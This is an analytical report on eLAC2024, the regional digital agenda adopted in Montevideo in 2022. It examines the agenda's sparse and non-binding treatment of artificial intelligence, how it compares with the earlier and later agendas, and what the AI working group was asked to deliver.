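# eLAC2024: the 2022 Montevideo ministerial conference and its objectives on artificial intelligence

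## What eLAC2024 is and how it was adopted in Montevideo

eLAC2024 is the digital policy agenda that governments of Latin America and the Caribbean adopted in Montevideo, Uruguay, on 18 November 2022 for the two years that followed. Its 31 goals fall under four pillars and run from rural broadband to digital payments, and a list of ten numerical targets closes the text. One goal names artificial intelligence (AI).

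The agenda is one in a series called eLAC, which governments have continued since 2005 with the help of the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). ECLAC, which has its headquarters in Santiago, Chile, studies the region's economies, advises governments and brings them together, but it cannot legislate for them. As eLAC's technical secretariat, it organises the meetings, writes the background papers and gathers the statistics. The governments make the decisions at the Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean.

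### From the World Summit to a two-year agenda

The eLAC process grew out of preparations for the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005 to agree how information technology should serve development. Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Rio de Janeiro in June 2005 to prepare for the Tunis phase and approved a first regional plan of action, eLAC2007 (ECLAC, 2024). Each plan is named after the year in which it ends.

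Later agendas came at uneven intervals. Governments adopted eLAC2010 in San Salvador in February 2008 and eLAC2015 in Lima in November 2010, but did not adopt eLAC2018 for almost another five years. It had 23 objectives in five areas, according to SELA's *Countries in the Region Agree to Continue Strengthening Regional Cooperation* (2015). ECLAC now describes the agenda as renewed every two years, which fits the recent record: eLAC2022 dates from November 2020, eLAC2024 from November 2022 and eLAC2026 from November 2024. Governments adopted the current agenda, eLAC2028, in São Paulo on 2 December 2026, with AI in its title and 36 objectives, according to 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026). eLAC2024 is therefore two agendas old and no longer the region's present policy.

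### Quito and the secretariat's position paper

Ecuador chaired the process from 2020 to 2022, and governments met in Quito on 21 September 2022 to prepare for the Montevideo conference. ECLAC's *Report of the Eighth Ministerial Conference on the Information Society* (2023) refers to that meeting mainly in a footnote to the agenda, which states that the proposal reflects the Quito discussion. Much of the bargaining over the wording probably took place in Quito or in correspondence, because the report records none in Montevideo.

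ECLAC also prepared a position paper for the conference, *A digital path for sustainable development in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2022). Its Executive Secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, presented the paper after the opening session and closed with five recommendations:

1. Create enabling conditions. ECLAC had in mind wider network coverage, faster deployment of 5G, training in digital skills, and a "basic digital basket" of devices and broadband service for households that cannot afford them.
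2. Develop digital solutions for well-being, chiefly online public services and social policy that draws on better data.
3. Promote digital transformation in production, with help for start-ups and smaller firms and wider use of advanced technologies in traditional sectors.
4. Establish digital governance. This covers the seniority and budgets of the agencies in charge of digital policy, as well as cybersecurity, data protection, competition and labour rules.
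5. Strengthen regional cooperation and integration, above all by building a regional digital market.

The basket shows the kind of problem that most concerned ECLAC. ECLAC calculated that in some cases its cost equaled 44% of the income of the most vulnerable households, so the paper treats it as a candidate for subsidy.

AI has a modest place in ECLAC's position paper. ECLAC named ethics and AI among the emerging areas where countries needed new regulation and institutions. It asked for transparency in the public sector's use of predictive algorithms, and it wanted national digital agendas to include measures for deploying AI, blockchain and the Internet of things. These proposals are not government commitments. ECLAC's *Documents* page on the conference website lists only the agenda and the declaration as decisions, and it lists the position paper as a working document.

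### The conference of 16–18 November 2022

ECLAC organised the conference with AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for e-government and the information society. Thirteen ECLAC member countries sent representatives: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay and Uruguay. ECLAC's closing-day press release, *Countries of the Region Approved the Digital Agenda for Latin America* (2022), gives the number as 14. Thirteen is the more reliable figure because the official report names each country and lists its delegates.

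That is well under half of the 33 countries the agenda is meant for. The Dominican Republic was the only Caribbean island state present, although the deputy head of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union spoke on a panel. Colombia, Mexico and Peru were also not among the thirteen. A Mexican commercial attaché and an economic attaché from the Peruvian embassy registered as "other participants", and Peru's secretary for digital government joined a panel remotely, but this did not amount to sending a delegation to adopt the text.

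Only one of the thirteen lead representatives at the ministerial conference, Paraguay's, was a minister. Most of the others were deputy ministers or heads of agencies. El Salvador sent a specialist from the presidency's innovation office, Guatemala sent its telecommunications authority's manager for telephone regulation, and Panama sent a diplomat from its embassy in Montevideo. None of the delegations included anyone with AI in their job title.

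The delegations elected Uruguay as chair, and Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Ecuador as vice-chairs. These seven countries became the Presiding Officers, who steer the process until the next conference.

Google, Amazon Web Services, Huawei, Telefónica and the Argentine e-commerce firm Mercado Libre had speakers on panels, as did the trade associations of the region's telecommunications operators and internet companies. The European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization and the development bank CAF also sent speakers, along with bodies that help run the internet, such as ICANN and the regional address registry LACNIC. Civil society had a smaller part. Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, and Observacom, which studies media regulation, each had a registered participant but no panellist.

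AI hardly figured in any of this. The thirteen panels dealt with these subjects:

- investment and connectivity
- the regional digital market
- innovation and entrepreneurship
- digital inclusion
- jobs and skills
- cybersecurity
- the measurement of digital progress
- farming technology
- digital commerce and smaller firms
- the green transition
- smart cities
- digital government
- international cooperation

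ECLAC's official summary of the three-day conference mentions AI twice. In the opening speech, Hebert Paguas, AGESIC's executive director, said that work had begun in earnest on AI, machine learning and blockchain, with a focus on the private sector and the aim of simpler services. Speakers on the innovation panel later listed AI among emerging technologies that could raise productivity, in words close to those of the one eLAC2024 goal that mentions AI. An Argentine undersecretary also described a government chatbot called TINA, though the summary does not class it as AI. Speakers may well have said more about AI than the summary records. Still, the conference closed twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its programme gives a fair picture of AI's priority in regional digital policy just before then.

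The delegations then adopted the agenda and the declaration together, under the last item of business. ECLAC describes this step in one sentence and mentions no vote, amendment or reservation. The two texts are annexes 1 and 2 of the official report, UN document LC/CMSI.8/6. The report was originally written in Spanish, so disputes over wording should be checked against that version.

### What the declaration resolves, and whether it binds anyone

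The declaration's full title, "Building together in the digital age", distinguishes it from other texts called the "Montevideo Declaration". One of these, the *Montevideo Declaration* (2013), came from the fourth conference in the same series. It covers eLAC2015 and other matters, including a dispute over who could register the internet domain ".amazon".

The 2022 declaration has a long preamble and seven resolutions. In the first, governments adopt eLAC2024. In the second, they undertake to continue strengthening regional cooperation by "formulating a programme of cooperation activities for the 2022–2024 period". In the third, they recognise the part played by the private sector, civil society, the technical community and the development banks in drawing up the agenda, and invite them to help carry it out. In the other four, they thank Ecuador for its time as chair, ECLAC for its work as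 secretariat, Uruguay for its hospitality, and Chile for offering to host the next conference in 2024. The declaration does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", and the closest reference is a line in the preamble about promoting the use of "emerging technologies".

The second resolution is therefore the most important, because it is the only one that requires governments to produce something new, but it lacks detail. The declaration does not set a deadline for the programme or assign anyone to draft it, and it requires no minimum content beyond dialogue, shared experience, knowledge management and capacity-building. Someone checking whether governments kept this promise would look for a document setting out such a programme. A few workshops during 2023 and 2024 would be evidence of cooperation, but not of a programme.

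Neither the declaration nor the agenda is legally binding. Both lack the clauses a treaty normally has on how states consent to it and when it enters into force, and neither obliges a country to change a law or report on what it has done. Twenty-two of the 31 goals begin with "Promote", and a government can promote something for two years without any particular result. A few goals begin with firmer verbs, such as "Ensure" and "Adopt", but they have no dates or enforcement procedure.

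eLAC2024 also has no dedicated funding. The preamble highlights the need to "provide resources" to the agencies that run digital policy, and one of the goals repeats this, but neither text creates a fund, specifies an amount or calls for contributions from any country. In 2013 governments resolved to look for financial mechanisms to support their work plan, but the 2022 declaration contains no such resolution. It also does not provide for sanctions, complaints or a review of individual countries, so a government that ignored eLAC2024 altogether would break no rule.

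eLAC2024 is a political commitment, but the declaration and the official report differ on which countries made it. The declaration opens in the name of "the representatives of the countries of Latin America and the Caribbean", while the report attributes the adoption to the countries participating in the conference. For the governments that did not attend, eLAC2024 is better read as a regional reference text than as a promise they made.

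### The argument over agendas that do not bind

One objection to this kind of agreement is that governments get credit for signing a commitment but face no penalty if they fail to keep it. Civil-society groups raised this concern in a related ECLAC process on social policy. In a declaration published by CLADE (2025), a regional network for the right to education, they called on the region's governments to make clear, measurable and binding commitments ahead of a world social summit. The declaration is not about eLAC, but eLAC2024 would not meet its demand for binding commitments or, on AI, for measurable ones, since none of eLAC2024's ten targets deals with AI.

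ECLAC has conceded part of this. Its review of the World Summit process, from which eLAC came, listed limited resources, weak coordination, difficulties with monitoring and a lack of political will among the obstacles. The review concerned the summit's outcomes in general, but a regional agenda with no budget and no duty to report is open to the same problems. ECLAC's 2022 position paper had already urged countries to fund their national digital agendas adequately and provide a way to assess them.

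ECLAC argues for eLAC by pointing to what regular meetings make possible. ECLAC's *Digitalization is a Priority for Transforming the Development Model in Latin America* reports that, on the opening day in Montevideo, Salazar-Xirinachs credited the agenda with creating "enormous capacities in terms of dialogue and cooperation" over 17 years. According to the more specific 2024 submission, governments have renewed the agreement at successive conferences, and officials compare experience in working groups and at a yearly training school. ECLAC has also written statistical manuals and trained national statistical offices so that countries measure digital access and skills in the same way, and in 2022 it launched an observatory to publish the results.

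All of this evidence comes from the body that runs the process, and most of it is a record of activity. It shows that officials met and learned from each other, which has some value, but not that any country adopted a policy it would not have adopted anyway. The statistical work is the most solid item, because comparable figures are hard to produce without a common forum. eLAC deserves only part of the credit for it, since ECLAC did the same work through a global partnership on technology statistics and the region's statistical conference.

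Attendance is a more independent sign. Thirteen countries came to Montevideo, 23 came to Santiago in 2024, and 24 approved eLAC2028 in São Paulo, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026). Governments didn't have to attend, but they did so in growing numbers, perhaps because they found the meetings useful or because AI had made the subject harder to ignore. The agenda can also be changed quickly because it needs no ratification. AI went from a single goal in 2022 to the agenda's title in 2026, and a treaty would have been hard to revise that fast.

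## What the agenda says on AI, ethics, data and digital governance

Governments adopted ECLAC's *Digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2024)* (2022), an eight-page UN document dated 18 November 2022 (LC/CMSI.8/5). Annex 1 of the official conference report reproduces it. Either version is suitable for quoting the agenda's goals, but two other ECLAC publications are easy to mistake for the agenda.

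ECLAC's *Proposed digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC 2024)* (2022) is the draft of 9 November 2022, symbol LC/CMSI.8/4. The symbol is the safest way to tell it from the adopted text, because both have eight pages and the adopted text is still worded as a proposal.

ECLAC's web page *Digital Agenda 2024* is more misleading. It lists nine policy areas, whereas eLAC2024 has four pillars. Apart from small differences in translation, the nine match the headings of the previous agenda, ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2022)* (2020), and they include an area on the pandemic that eLAC2024 does not have. ECLAC probably changed the page's title and kept the old text. This matters for AI in particular because the page has a whole area on emerging technologies, with AI as the first example, and eLAC2024 has no such area.

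### The four pillars

| Pillar | Subsections | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations for a digital age for all | Infrastructure and connectivity | 1–3 |
| | Digital skills and competencies | 4–7 |
| | Governance, security and enabling environment | 8–12 |
| Productive and sustainable digital transformation | Digital economy, entrepreneurship and innovation | 13–16 |
| | Digitalization for sustainability | 17–19 |
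| Digital transformation for well-being | Digital inclusion for equal opportunities | 20–22 |
| | Public innovation and digital transformation of the State | 23–29 |
| New digital partnerships for prosperity | Regional digital cooperation and integration | 30–31 |

The ten numerical targets come at the end of the fourth pillar, although they deal with subjects from the other three.

AI appears in the second pillar, among the goals on the digital economy. The governance goals, in the first pillar, do not mention it. Governments thus treated AI as a matter of economic growth, and the wording of Goal 13 is consistent with this.

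### Goal 13, the one goal on AI

In Goal 13, governments undertake to promote "the effective use of emerging digital technologies" in order to raise productivity and encourage innovation and new businesses. The goal singles out solutions based on AI, green technologies and the Internet of things (machines and everyday objects with a network connection). It is the only goal in the agenda that mentions ethics, and it does so in its closing condition, "safeguarding the protection of human rights and the ethical use of technology".

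The main verb is "promote", so the condition applies to governments' promotion of use. On a strict reading, it therefore covers only the AI that a government encourages, and would not cover face-recognition software that a police force bought without encouragement from a digital ministry. The condition could also be read more loosely as applying to technology in general. The agenda's introduction gives some support for this reading, since it calls for attention to human rights, privacy and employment across the whole process of digitalization. The text does not make clear which reading is correct.

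"Ethical use" is also vague. Goal 13 lists no ethical principles and refers to no outside standard, so a government could call almost any use of AI ethical without contradicting it. It does not define AI either. Its reference to human rights is more precise, because governments already have obligations under human rights treaties and a critic can point to a particular right.

### A test for reading any goal

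Four questions help to separate a checkable commitment from a statement of intent: who must act, what must they do, by when, and how would anyone know whether they had done it? Goal 11, on cybersecurity, is a useful contrast with Goal 13 because both begin with "Promote" and neither is binding.

| Question | Goal 13: AI and other emerging technologies | Goal 11: cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Governments, by implication | Governments, by implication |
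| What must they do? | Promote use, with safeguards for rights and ethics | Promote policies and strategies backed by institutions and regulation |
| By when? | No date | No date in the goal, but a related target for 2024 |
| How would anyone know? | No indicator | The number of countries with a national cybersecurity strategy |

Goal 11 does better mainly because its subject is more concrete, since a national strategy either exists or does not. The goal also describes what the policies should make possible, including exchanging information, protecting critical infrastructure and creating computer emergency response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. It requires the frameworks to be consistent with international standards and human rights. The agenda does not formally attach its targets to its goals, but the target of 20 countries with a national cybersecurity strategy, up from 13 of 33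 in 2020, clearly belongs to this one.

Even so, Goal 11 only partly passes. The target is for the region as a whole, so if 20 countries have a strategy, the other 13 have not broken any promise. It also doesn't measure the quality of the strategies, so a country could count towards it by publishing one that it never funds.

Goal 13 fails on the last two questions and is vague on the second. A ministry that paid farmers to install networked soil sensors would be promoting the Internet of things, so it would be acting on Goal 13 without doing anything about AI. Another ministry might give grants to AI start-ups without attaching conditions about rights, which would meet the first half of the goal but not the second. A third might publish guidelines on AI ethics, which would be relevant to the safeguards but would not promote the use of AI.

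A country therefore acted on the AI part of Goal 13 if it adopted a measure during the agenda's two-year term that encouraged the use of AI, and if a safeguard applied to it. Meeting both conditions would not show that the country acted because of eLAC2024, since many governments had their own reasons for supporting AI.

### Skills, institutions, law and security

Several other goals cover AI without naming it. Goal 6 deals with skills for present and future jobs, "especially in cybersecurity and emerging technologies", and encourages companies and governments to provide continuous training. Goal 13 treats AI as an emerging technology, so a course in machine learning would count towards Goal 6, but a country could act on the goal by teaching other new technologies instead of AI.

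Under Goal 8, governments undertake to strengthen the public bodies in charge of digital policy, give them resources, and improve coordination within government and with companies and other interested groups. An agency such as Uruguay's AGESIC could use this goal to argue for a larger budget or a team that works on AI. The goal does not require any country to put a particular body in charge of AI.

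Goal 9 is the most useful goal for someone who wants AI regulation. It asks governments to "ensure" an updated legal and regulatory framework that provides legal certainty and trust and protects "the rights of individuals in the digital environment". It also refers to internationally agreed principles. An AI law would fit this description, but so would a law on electronic contracts or online consumer rights, and the goal does not specify which laws need updating. A campaigner can fairly cite Goal 9 in support of an AI bill, but cannot claim that a country without an AI law has failed to meet the goal.

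Goals 11 and 12 cover security. Goal 12 addresses how countries prevent and investigate cybercrime, and includes stronger state capacities, common standards for crime statistics, and regional networks for mutual assistance. Both goals are relevant to attacks on AI systems and to criminals' use of AI. They do not address harm from an AI system that works as its owner intended. For example, a bank's software might reject loan applicants because of where they live, which involves no attack and may not be a crime.

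Goal 30, in the fourth pillar, is the agenda's closest equivalent to a goal on international technology governance. In it, governments undertake to improve regional cooperation on digital issues, including forums on Internet governance, the process by which governments, companies, engineers and civil society settle the internet's technical standards and rules. The goal lists an unusually large number of values, including democracy, "the sovereignty of peoples", freedom of choice and security. The forums could discuss AI, since the phrase "digital issues" is broad enough to include it. But the values apply to the cooperation, and the goal sets no rule for any technology.

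### Four goals on data

AI systems depend on data, so the data goals are relevant too, though their purpose is mostly better administration.

- **Goal 10** covers statistics on how the economy and society adopt digital technology, with special emphasis on the agenda's own goals. Read literally, this includes Goal 13, so countries should have been improving their figures on AI use. None of the ten targets does so.
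- **Goal 25** covers interoperability, meaning that different agencies' computer systems can exchange information, along with data governance. The stated aim is to improve decision-making and public management.
- **Goal 26** covers open government and open data, with the aims of transparency, innovation, accountability and citizen participation.
- **Goal 28** covers digital identity and government use of cloud computing, where an agency runs its systems on computers it reaches over the internet. The goal presents digital identity as a way to include more people in the digital economy.

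Goal 25 treats "data governance" as part of running the state well, alongside "adequate management of people, processes and technology". In debates about AI, the term often refers to limits on what organisations may do with people's information, so its use here could mislead readers. A government that merged its health and tax records to make better decisions could present this as progress on Goal 25, and the goal itself would not require it to ask the people concerned.

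Goal 26 leaves a similar gap, because publishing a ministry's data does not reveal how its software uses that data to rank or reject applicants. ECLAC's position paper for the conference had called for transparency about predictive algorithms in the public sector, but no goal in the adopted agenda covers this.

### What the agenda leaves out

eLAC2024 contains no duties for the companies that develop AI or the organisations that use it. Companies appear in the goals as partners who train workers, share information or work with governments. The agenda does not sort AI systems by risk, so a chatbot that gives out office hours and a program that decides who receives a welfare payment come under the same sentence. It has no provision for safety testing before or after release, for reporting accidents, or for people to challenge an automated decision.

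eLAC2024 also has no separate goal on personal data. Neither "privacy" nor "personal data" appears in any of the 31 goals, and privacy is mentioned only in the introduction. Goal 11 includes "the protection of data", but in a goal on cybersecurity this chiefly means keeping data safe from attackers. In the legal sense, data protection also limits what the rightful holder may do with the data. Goal 9, which refers to individuals' rights, is the best basis for arguing that the agenda covers privacy.

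The agenda's omission of risk categories and testing procedures is easy to defend. It gives each goal only one sentence, and these subjects need definitions and enforcement, which national parliaments can provide. Lack of space is a weaker reason for omitting privacy, transparency and accountability in AI, because the region's governments had fitted all three into one sentence two years earlier.

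### The fuller wording of 2020

That sentence is Goal 22 of eLAC2022, which concerns the use of emerging technologies, "especially artificial intelligence and 5G technology", and lists seven factors to take into account: ethics, impartiality, transparency, accountability, security, privacy and non-discrimination. Goal 13 of eLAC2024 keeps ethics but no longer names the other six as considerations for AI. It adds human rights, which could be read as covering privacy and non-discrimination.

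eLAC2024 uses firmer verbs than Goal 22 but has less content. In Goal 22 governments undertook only to "consider" the use of these technologies, which they could do without taking any action. eLAC2024's "promote" is a little stronger, and its "safeguarding" is stronger than Goal 22's "taking into account". But the earlier content was probably more useful for checking compliance, because one can at least ask whether a national AI policy deals with each of the seven factors Goal 22 listed.

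Coverage of personal data shrank more between eLAC2022 and eLAC2024. Goal 25 of eLAC2022 called for coordinated action on privacy and personal data protection, including restrictions on "improper and unauthorized use of data". Goal 36 called for stronger data protection rules so that governments' exceptional access to personal data in a crisis such as COVID-19 would not compromise people's privacy. Data protection also appeared in a goal on making digital regulation more consistent across the region. Another goal, on digital health, included "validation of the use of emerging technologies", the closest eLAC2022 came to calling for AI testing. None of this wording appears in eLAC2024.

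Neither agenda explains the cuts. The number of goals fell from 39 to 31, and the section on the pandemic, which contained Goals 36 and 38, had become less urgent. The drafters may also have thought that Goal 9 covered privacy. But Goal 25 was unrelated to the pandemic, so its removal is harder to explain.

### What the timing of ChatGPT explains

Timing partly explains the agenda's thin treatment of AI. The Montevideo conference closed twelve days before the release of ChatGPT, and the agenda's wording reflected the Quito discussion two months earlier. The agenda contains nothing about chatbots that can write essays or computer code, or about a few foreign companies supplying the same general-purpose model to schools, courts and businesses. In November 2022 most ministries had little reason to put these questions at the top of a digital agenda.

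The timing cannot explain why the agenda has less on privacy and transparency than its predecessor. Governments already knew about those problems in 2020, and in 2022 ECLAC's own position paper named ethics and AI as an area in need of regulation. The timing also cannot explain the lack of an AI indicator. Governments could have counted national AI strategies, just as they counted cybersecurity strategies, without knowing what was about to happen.

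### AI in eLAC2026 and eLAC2028

The next agenda, ECLAC's *Digital Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean (eLAC2026)* (2024), gives AI far more space. Seven of its 38 objectives mention AI, compared with one goal in each of the two previous agendas. The objectives fall under three axes and three thematic pillars, and the third axis covers innovation, emerging technologies and AI.

Four of the seven deal with AI alone:

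- **Objective 10** is to establish guidelines and regulations for the development and use of AI. They should give priority to democracy, human rights, privacy and transparency, among other things, and should reduce bias while leaving room for innovation.
- **Objective 11** is to apply AI in areas such as health, education and environmental protection, and to support its adoption in important industries.
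- **Objective 12** is to invest in AI research, education and training.
- **Objective 13** is to take part in international work on AI, including the development of talent, data and infrastructure.

Objective 10 fills several of the gaps in eLAC2024. It covers the development of AI as well as its use, and it includes "ensuring model security". The English phrase suggests protection against hackers, but ECLAC drafted the agenda in Spanish, where *seguridad* can mean security or safety. The objective may therefore also cover harmful behaviour by the models. It does not define *seguridad* or require any particular test.

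The other three objectives that mention AI concern computing power, adopting emerging technologies, and sharing software, AI models and data based on open standards. Personal data again has its own objective, Objective 6, which is to develop data protection frameworks with clear steps for compliance.

Objective 10 of eLAC2026 is much easier to check than Goal 13 of eLAC2024, because it calls for guidelines and regulations, which are documents that someone can look for. eLAC2026 also has a section on follow-up, which eLAC2024 lacks. Each country must appoint or endorse a national contact point, the Presiding Officers supervise the activities, and the Ministerial Conference evaluates whether countries have achieved the objectives. Objective 10 still has no deadline of its own. eLAC2026 does set a target on AI, which is to double the number of countries ranked as "pioneers" in the Latin American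 Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) from three to six. However, the index, which Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces, compares countries' general position in AI, so a country could rise in it without adopting the guidelines in Objective 10.

ChatGPT was surely one reason for the change, but not the only one. The introduction to eLAC2026 also refers to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024, less than two months before governments adopted eLAC2026.

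The current agenda, eLAC2028, aims to improve the capacities and conditions needed to build AI infrastructure and to deal with the economic and social changes that AI brings, according to 24 Horas. TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital como prioridad* (2026) presents digital sovereignty as the regional priority in its headline. Marco Llinás, who heads ECLAC's division for productive development, told the news agency EFE that digital sovereignty means giving countries more power to decide, so that they can make informed technology purchases, use several suppliers and have some control over the data in the data centres they host.

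In 2022, Goal 13 aimed to get more people and firms to use AI. By 2026, according to La Estrella de Panamá, the region wanted to produce value of its own instead of only consuming technology. 24 Horas summarises the new objectives without quoting them, so its report does not show whether they keep eLAC2026's wording on ethics, bias and model security. That is worth checking in the official text, given what happened to Goal 22 between 2020 and 2022.

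## The AI working group and what it was asked to deliver

Regional work on AI under eLAC2024 took place mainly in a working group, one of four formed after the Montevideo conference. The best source on the group's tasks is a short set of slides, ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), prepared for a meeting on 13 March 2024.

### Four groups and one secretariat

The groups dealt with AI, the digital economy, cybercrime and "meaningful connectivity", which means internet access good and affordable enough to be of real use. ECLAC was the secretariat, and other bodies coordinated the work:

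- **Digital economy.** The Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), a trade body, coordinated this group. According to ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Economía Digital* (2024), it was to map policies and write a paper of recommendations.
- **Meaningful connectivity.** Ministries and regulators from Peru, Brazil and Chile were to agree on a definition, turn it into an indicator and measure it in selected countries, as ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Conectividad Significativa* (2024) explains. They also planned a collection of good practices.
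- **Cybercrime.** Argentina's security ministry led this group. ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Ciberdelito* (2024) lists two guides, a document on best practices and a practical workshop.

These plans are the closest thing to the "programme of cooperation activities" that governments promised in the Montevideo Declaration. According to ECLAC, under the rules that governments adopted with eLAC2026, the Presiding Officers approve working groups and combine their plans into a programme of work. The eLAC2024 groups may well have worked the same way, but their plans are a collection of slides, not a programme that governments adopted.

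### The AI group's mandate

The AI group's purpose was to provide a forum for technical debate on the concepts and methods involved in designing AI policy. It had no mandate to set policy or to judge whether a country had acted on Goal 13, the AI goal.

Three bodies coordinated the group: Chile's CENIA, Uruguay's AGESIC, and Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation. Its term ran until the next Ministerial Conference, which took place in Santiago on 7 and 8 November 2024. The slides have a heading for a 2023–2024 timetable, but they give no deadlines for individual outputs, no budget, and no list of member countries.

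The slides list four outputs but no progress on any of them, though the group may not have been idle. The digital economy group's slides for the same meeting do describe progress, including a meeting in Montevideo on 13 December to discuss its mapping of policies. By March 2024 the AI group had less than eight months left.

### Output 1: a new edition of the regional AI index

The group's first task was to revise ILIA for 2024 by adding countries and, together with eLAC2024's measurement commission, refining it through statistical analysis. To complete the task, the group would need to produce a 2024 edition that covers more countries and explains what the statistical analysis changed.

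CENIA's *ILIA 2024* (2024) dates the launch of the index to August 2023, and the second edition followed a little over a year later. The first edition covered 12 countries and the second covered 19. The second also had more indicators and paid more attention to AI adoption by people and organisations, according to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (2026). So the part of the task about adding countries was done. The statistical part is harder to confirm, because adding indicators doesn't show that the existing ones were tested to see whether they measure what they should.

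The 2025 edition again covers 19 countries. It uses more than 100 sub-indicators in three dimensions, as ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) sets out:

- **Enabling factors** are what a country needs before it can do much with AI, such as data, computing infrastructure and trained people.
- **Research, development and adoption** covers what the country does with AI.
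- **Governance** covers the institutions, strategies and rules that apply to it.

The index calculates its scores by combining sub-indicators into indicators, and indicators into subdimensions such as "Data". It then combines the subdimensions into the three dimensions and a total out of 100.

Chile scored 66 for data availability in 2025, the highest in the region, according to CENIA. Mexico came next with 56.33, and 15 of the 19 countries scored below 50. Availability is only one part of the Data subdimension, which also covers capacities and governance, so a country can raise its Data score without making much more data available. The regional average for Data rose from 35.7 to 47.73, even though availability stagnated in several countries, because other parts improved. Ecuador, for instance, gained 30.49 points on capacities.

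Chile's score of 66 also does not measure whether Chilean agencies use AI ethically. The governance dimension is the best place to start on that question, but a high score for having a strategy would not show that anyone follows it. The volume of country sheets and methods by Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, provides a full country profile. Scores from different editions should be compared with care, since changes to the index can also change a score.

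### How much of ILIA's growth is the group's work?

The working group's plan probably made little difference to the index, though the evidence is thin. CENIA, one of the group's coordinators, had already published the index before the date of the slides, and an index of this kind needs new editions to stay useful. The plan may simply have included something CENIA was going to do anyway.

ILIA had many other backers. The 2024 launch programme, CENIA's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial*, lists opening speakers from ECLAC, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Union, UNESCO and the development bank CAF, as well as Chile's science minister. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also had speakers. Speaking at the launch doesn't prove that an organisation funded the index, but the programme never mentions the eLAC group. For the 2025 edition, ECLAC credits itself,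 CENIA and the EU–LAC Digital Alliance, a cooperation project between the European Union and the region.

ECLAC's own description of eLAC supports this. Marco Llinás Vargas's April 2026 slides, *La Agenda Digital Regional eLAC*, put ILIA under "knowledge and monitoring" and the AI working group under "policy dialogue".

The best argument that the group contributed is that adding seven countries takes local data and contacts, which a network of governments could have supplied. Minutes or acknowledgements showing that officials in the new countries provided data through the group would settle whether it did. Without them, we can say that the first output asked of the group largely appeared, but not that the group produced it.

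### Output 2: a map of AI in the public sector

The second task was to map uses of AI in national and local government, so that countries could learn from each other. A list of systems from several countries would fulfil this task if it explained what each system did and named the agency behind it. A chapter on general trends would not be enough, because an official in Paraguay could not use it to find the person in Chile who had already tried the same thing.

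No such map by the group appears to be public. The nearest equivalent is AGESIC's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, a survey of AI uses across Uruguay's state bodies. AGESIC carried it out with the country's access-to-information authority and planned to publish the cases in an online AI observatory. AGESIC attributes the survey to a commitment in Uruguay's open government plan for 2021–2024, so it is weak evidence of work for eLAC, even though AGESIC's role in the group would have made the survey a natural contribution to a regional map.

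ILIA doesn't provide a list of systems either. Its 2025 edition sorts countries into three levels of AI adoption in the public sector, which show roughly how far each country has got. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* uses these levels as background for its policy advice.

### Output 3: a test of minimum conditions

The third output was to be an instrument for assessing the minimum factors for using AI in the public sector. It would need to set out conditions more specific than a general statement that AI should be fair, and give agencies a way to check whether they met them.

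The closest match came out in 2026, more than a year after the group's original term had ended. Clavijo (2026), in *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, takes public bodies through ten steps in three phases: exploring the problem, developing a system, and running it in the real world. An agency that already has a prototype starts with a checklist of eight conditions:

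- a defined problem and public benefit
- support from senior management, with clear roles
- a main measure of success and criteria for stopping or going ahead
- an inventory of data with a legal basis and adequate quality
- principles and limits on use, including privacy and fairness
- a first assessment of risks and how to reduce them
- a plan for experiments
- a team from several disciplines, with a timetable

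If any condition is missing, the agency should go back to the first phase. Suppose a city council has bought software to rank applications for public housing. If the council has no legal basis for using applicants' tax records, it should resolve that before testing the software further. Under the guide, agencies should also compare AI with non-AI solutions, so the council might find that a simple points system would be enough.

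The guide's content is very close to what the group promised, but it is less clear who should get credit for it. According to the guide, an ECLAC consultant wrote it at ECLAC's digital transformation lab, with funding from Germany's development ministry. Its opening pages do not credit the AI group, but Llinás Vargas presents the guide under the heading of the AI working group. Both accounts could be true if the lab wrote the guide and the group discussed it, but neither source says so. The guide is best described as a late product that ECLAC associates with the group.

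### Output 4: workshops and UNESCO's principles

Fourth, the group was to coordinate with other organisations to arrange meetings and workshops on adopting AI, "especially" on applying UNESCO's ethical principles. To show that it had delivered, the group would need only a date, an agenda, a list of participants and some sign that it had organised the event.

The principles come from UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation is not binding. It has ten principles:

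1. proportionality and doing no harm
2. safety and security
3. fairness and non-discrimination
4. sustainability
5. privacy and data protection
6. human oversight and determination
7. transparency and explainability
8. responsibility and accountability
9. awareness and literacy
10. adaptive governance that involves many different groups

This was potentially the most useful part of the group's mandate, because officials could use the principles to define "ethical use", which Goal 13 leaves undefined. For example, if a welfare office used software to flag possible fraud, families should be able to find out why it flagged them, and an official should remain responsible for the decision to stop a payment. UNESCO also has a readiness assessment that countries can use to check how far they have put the Recommendation into practice.

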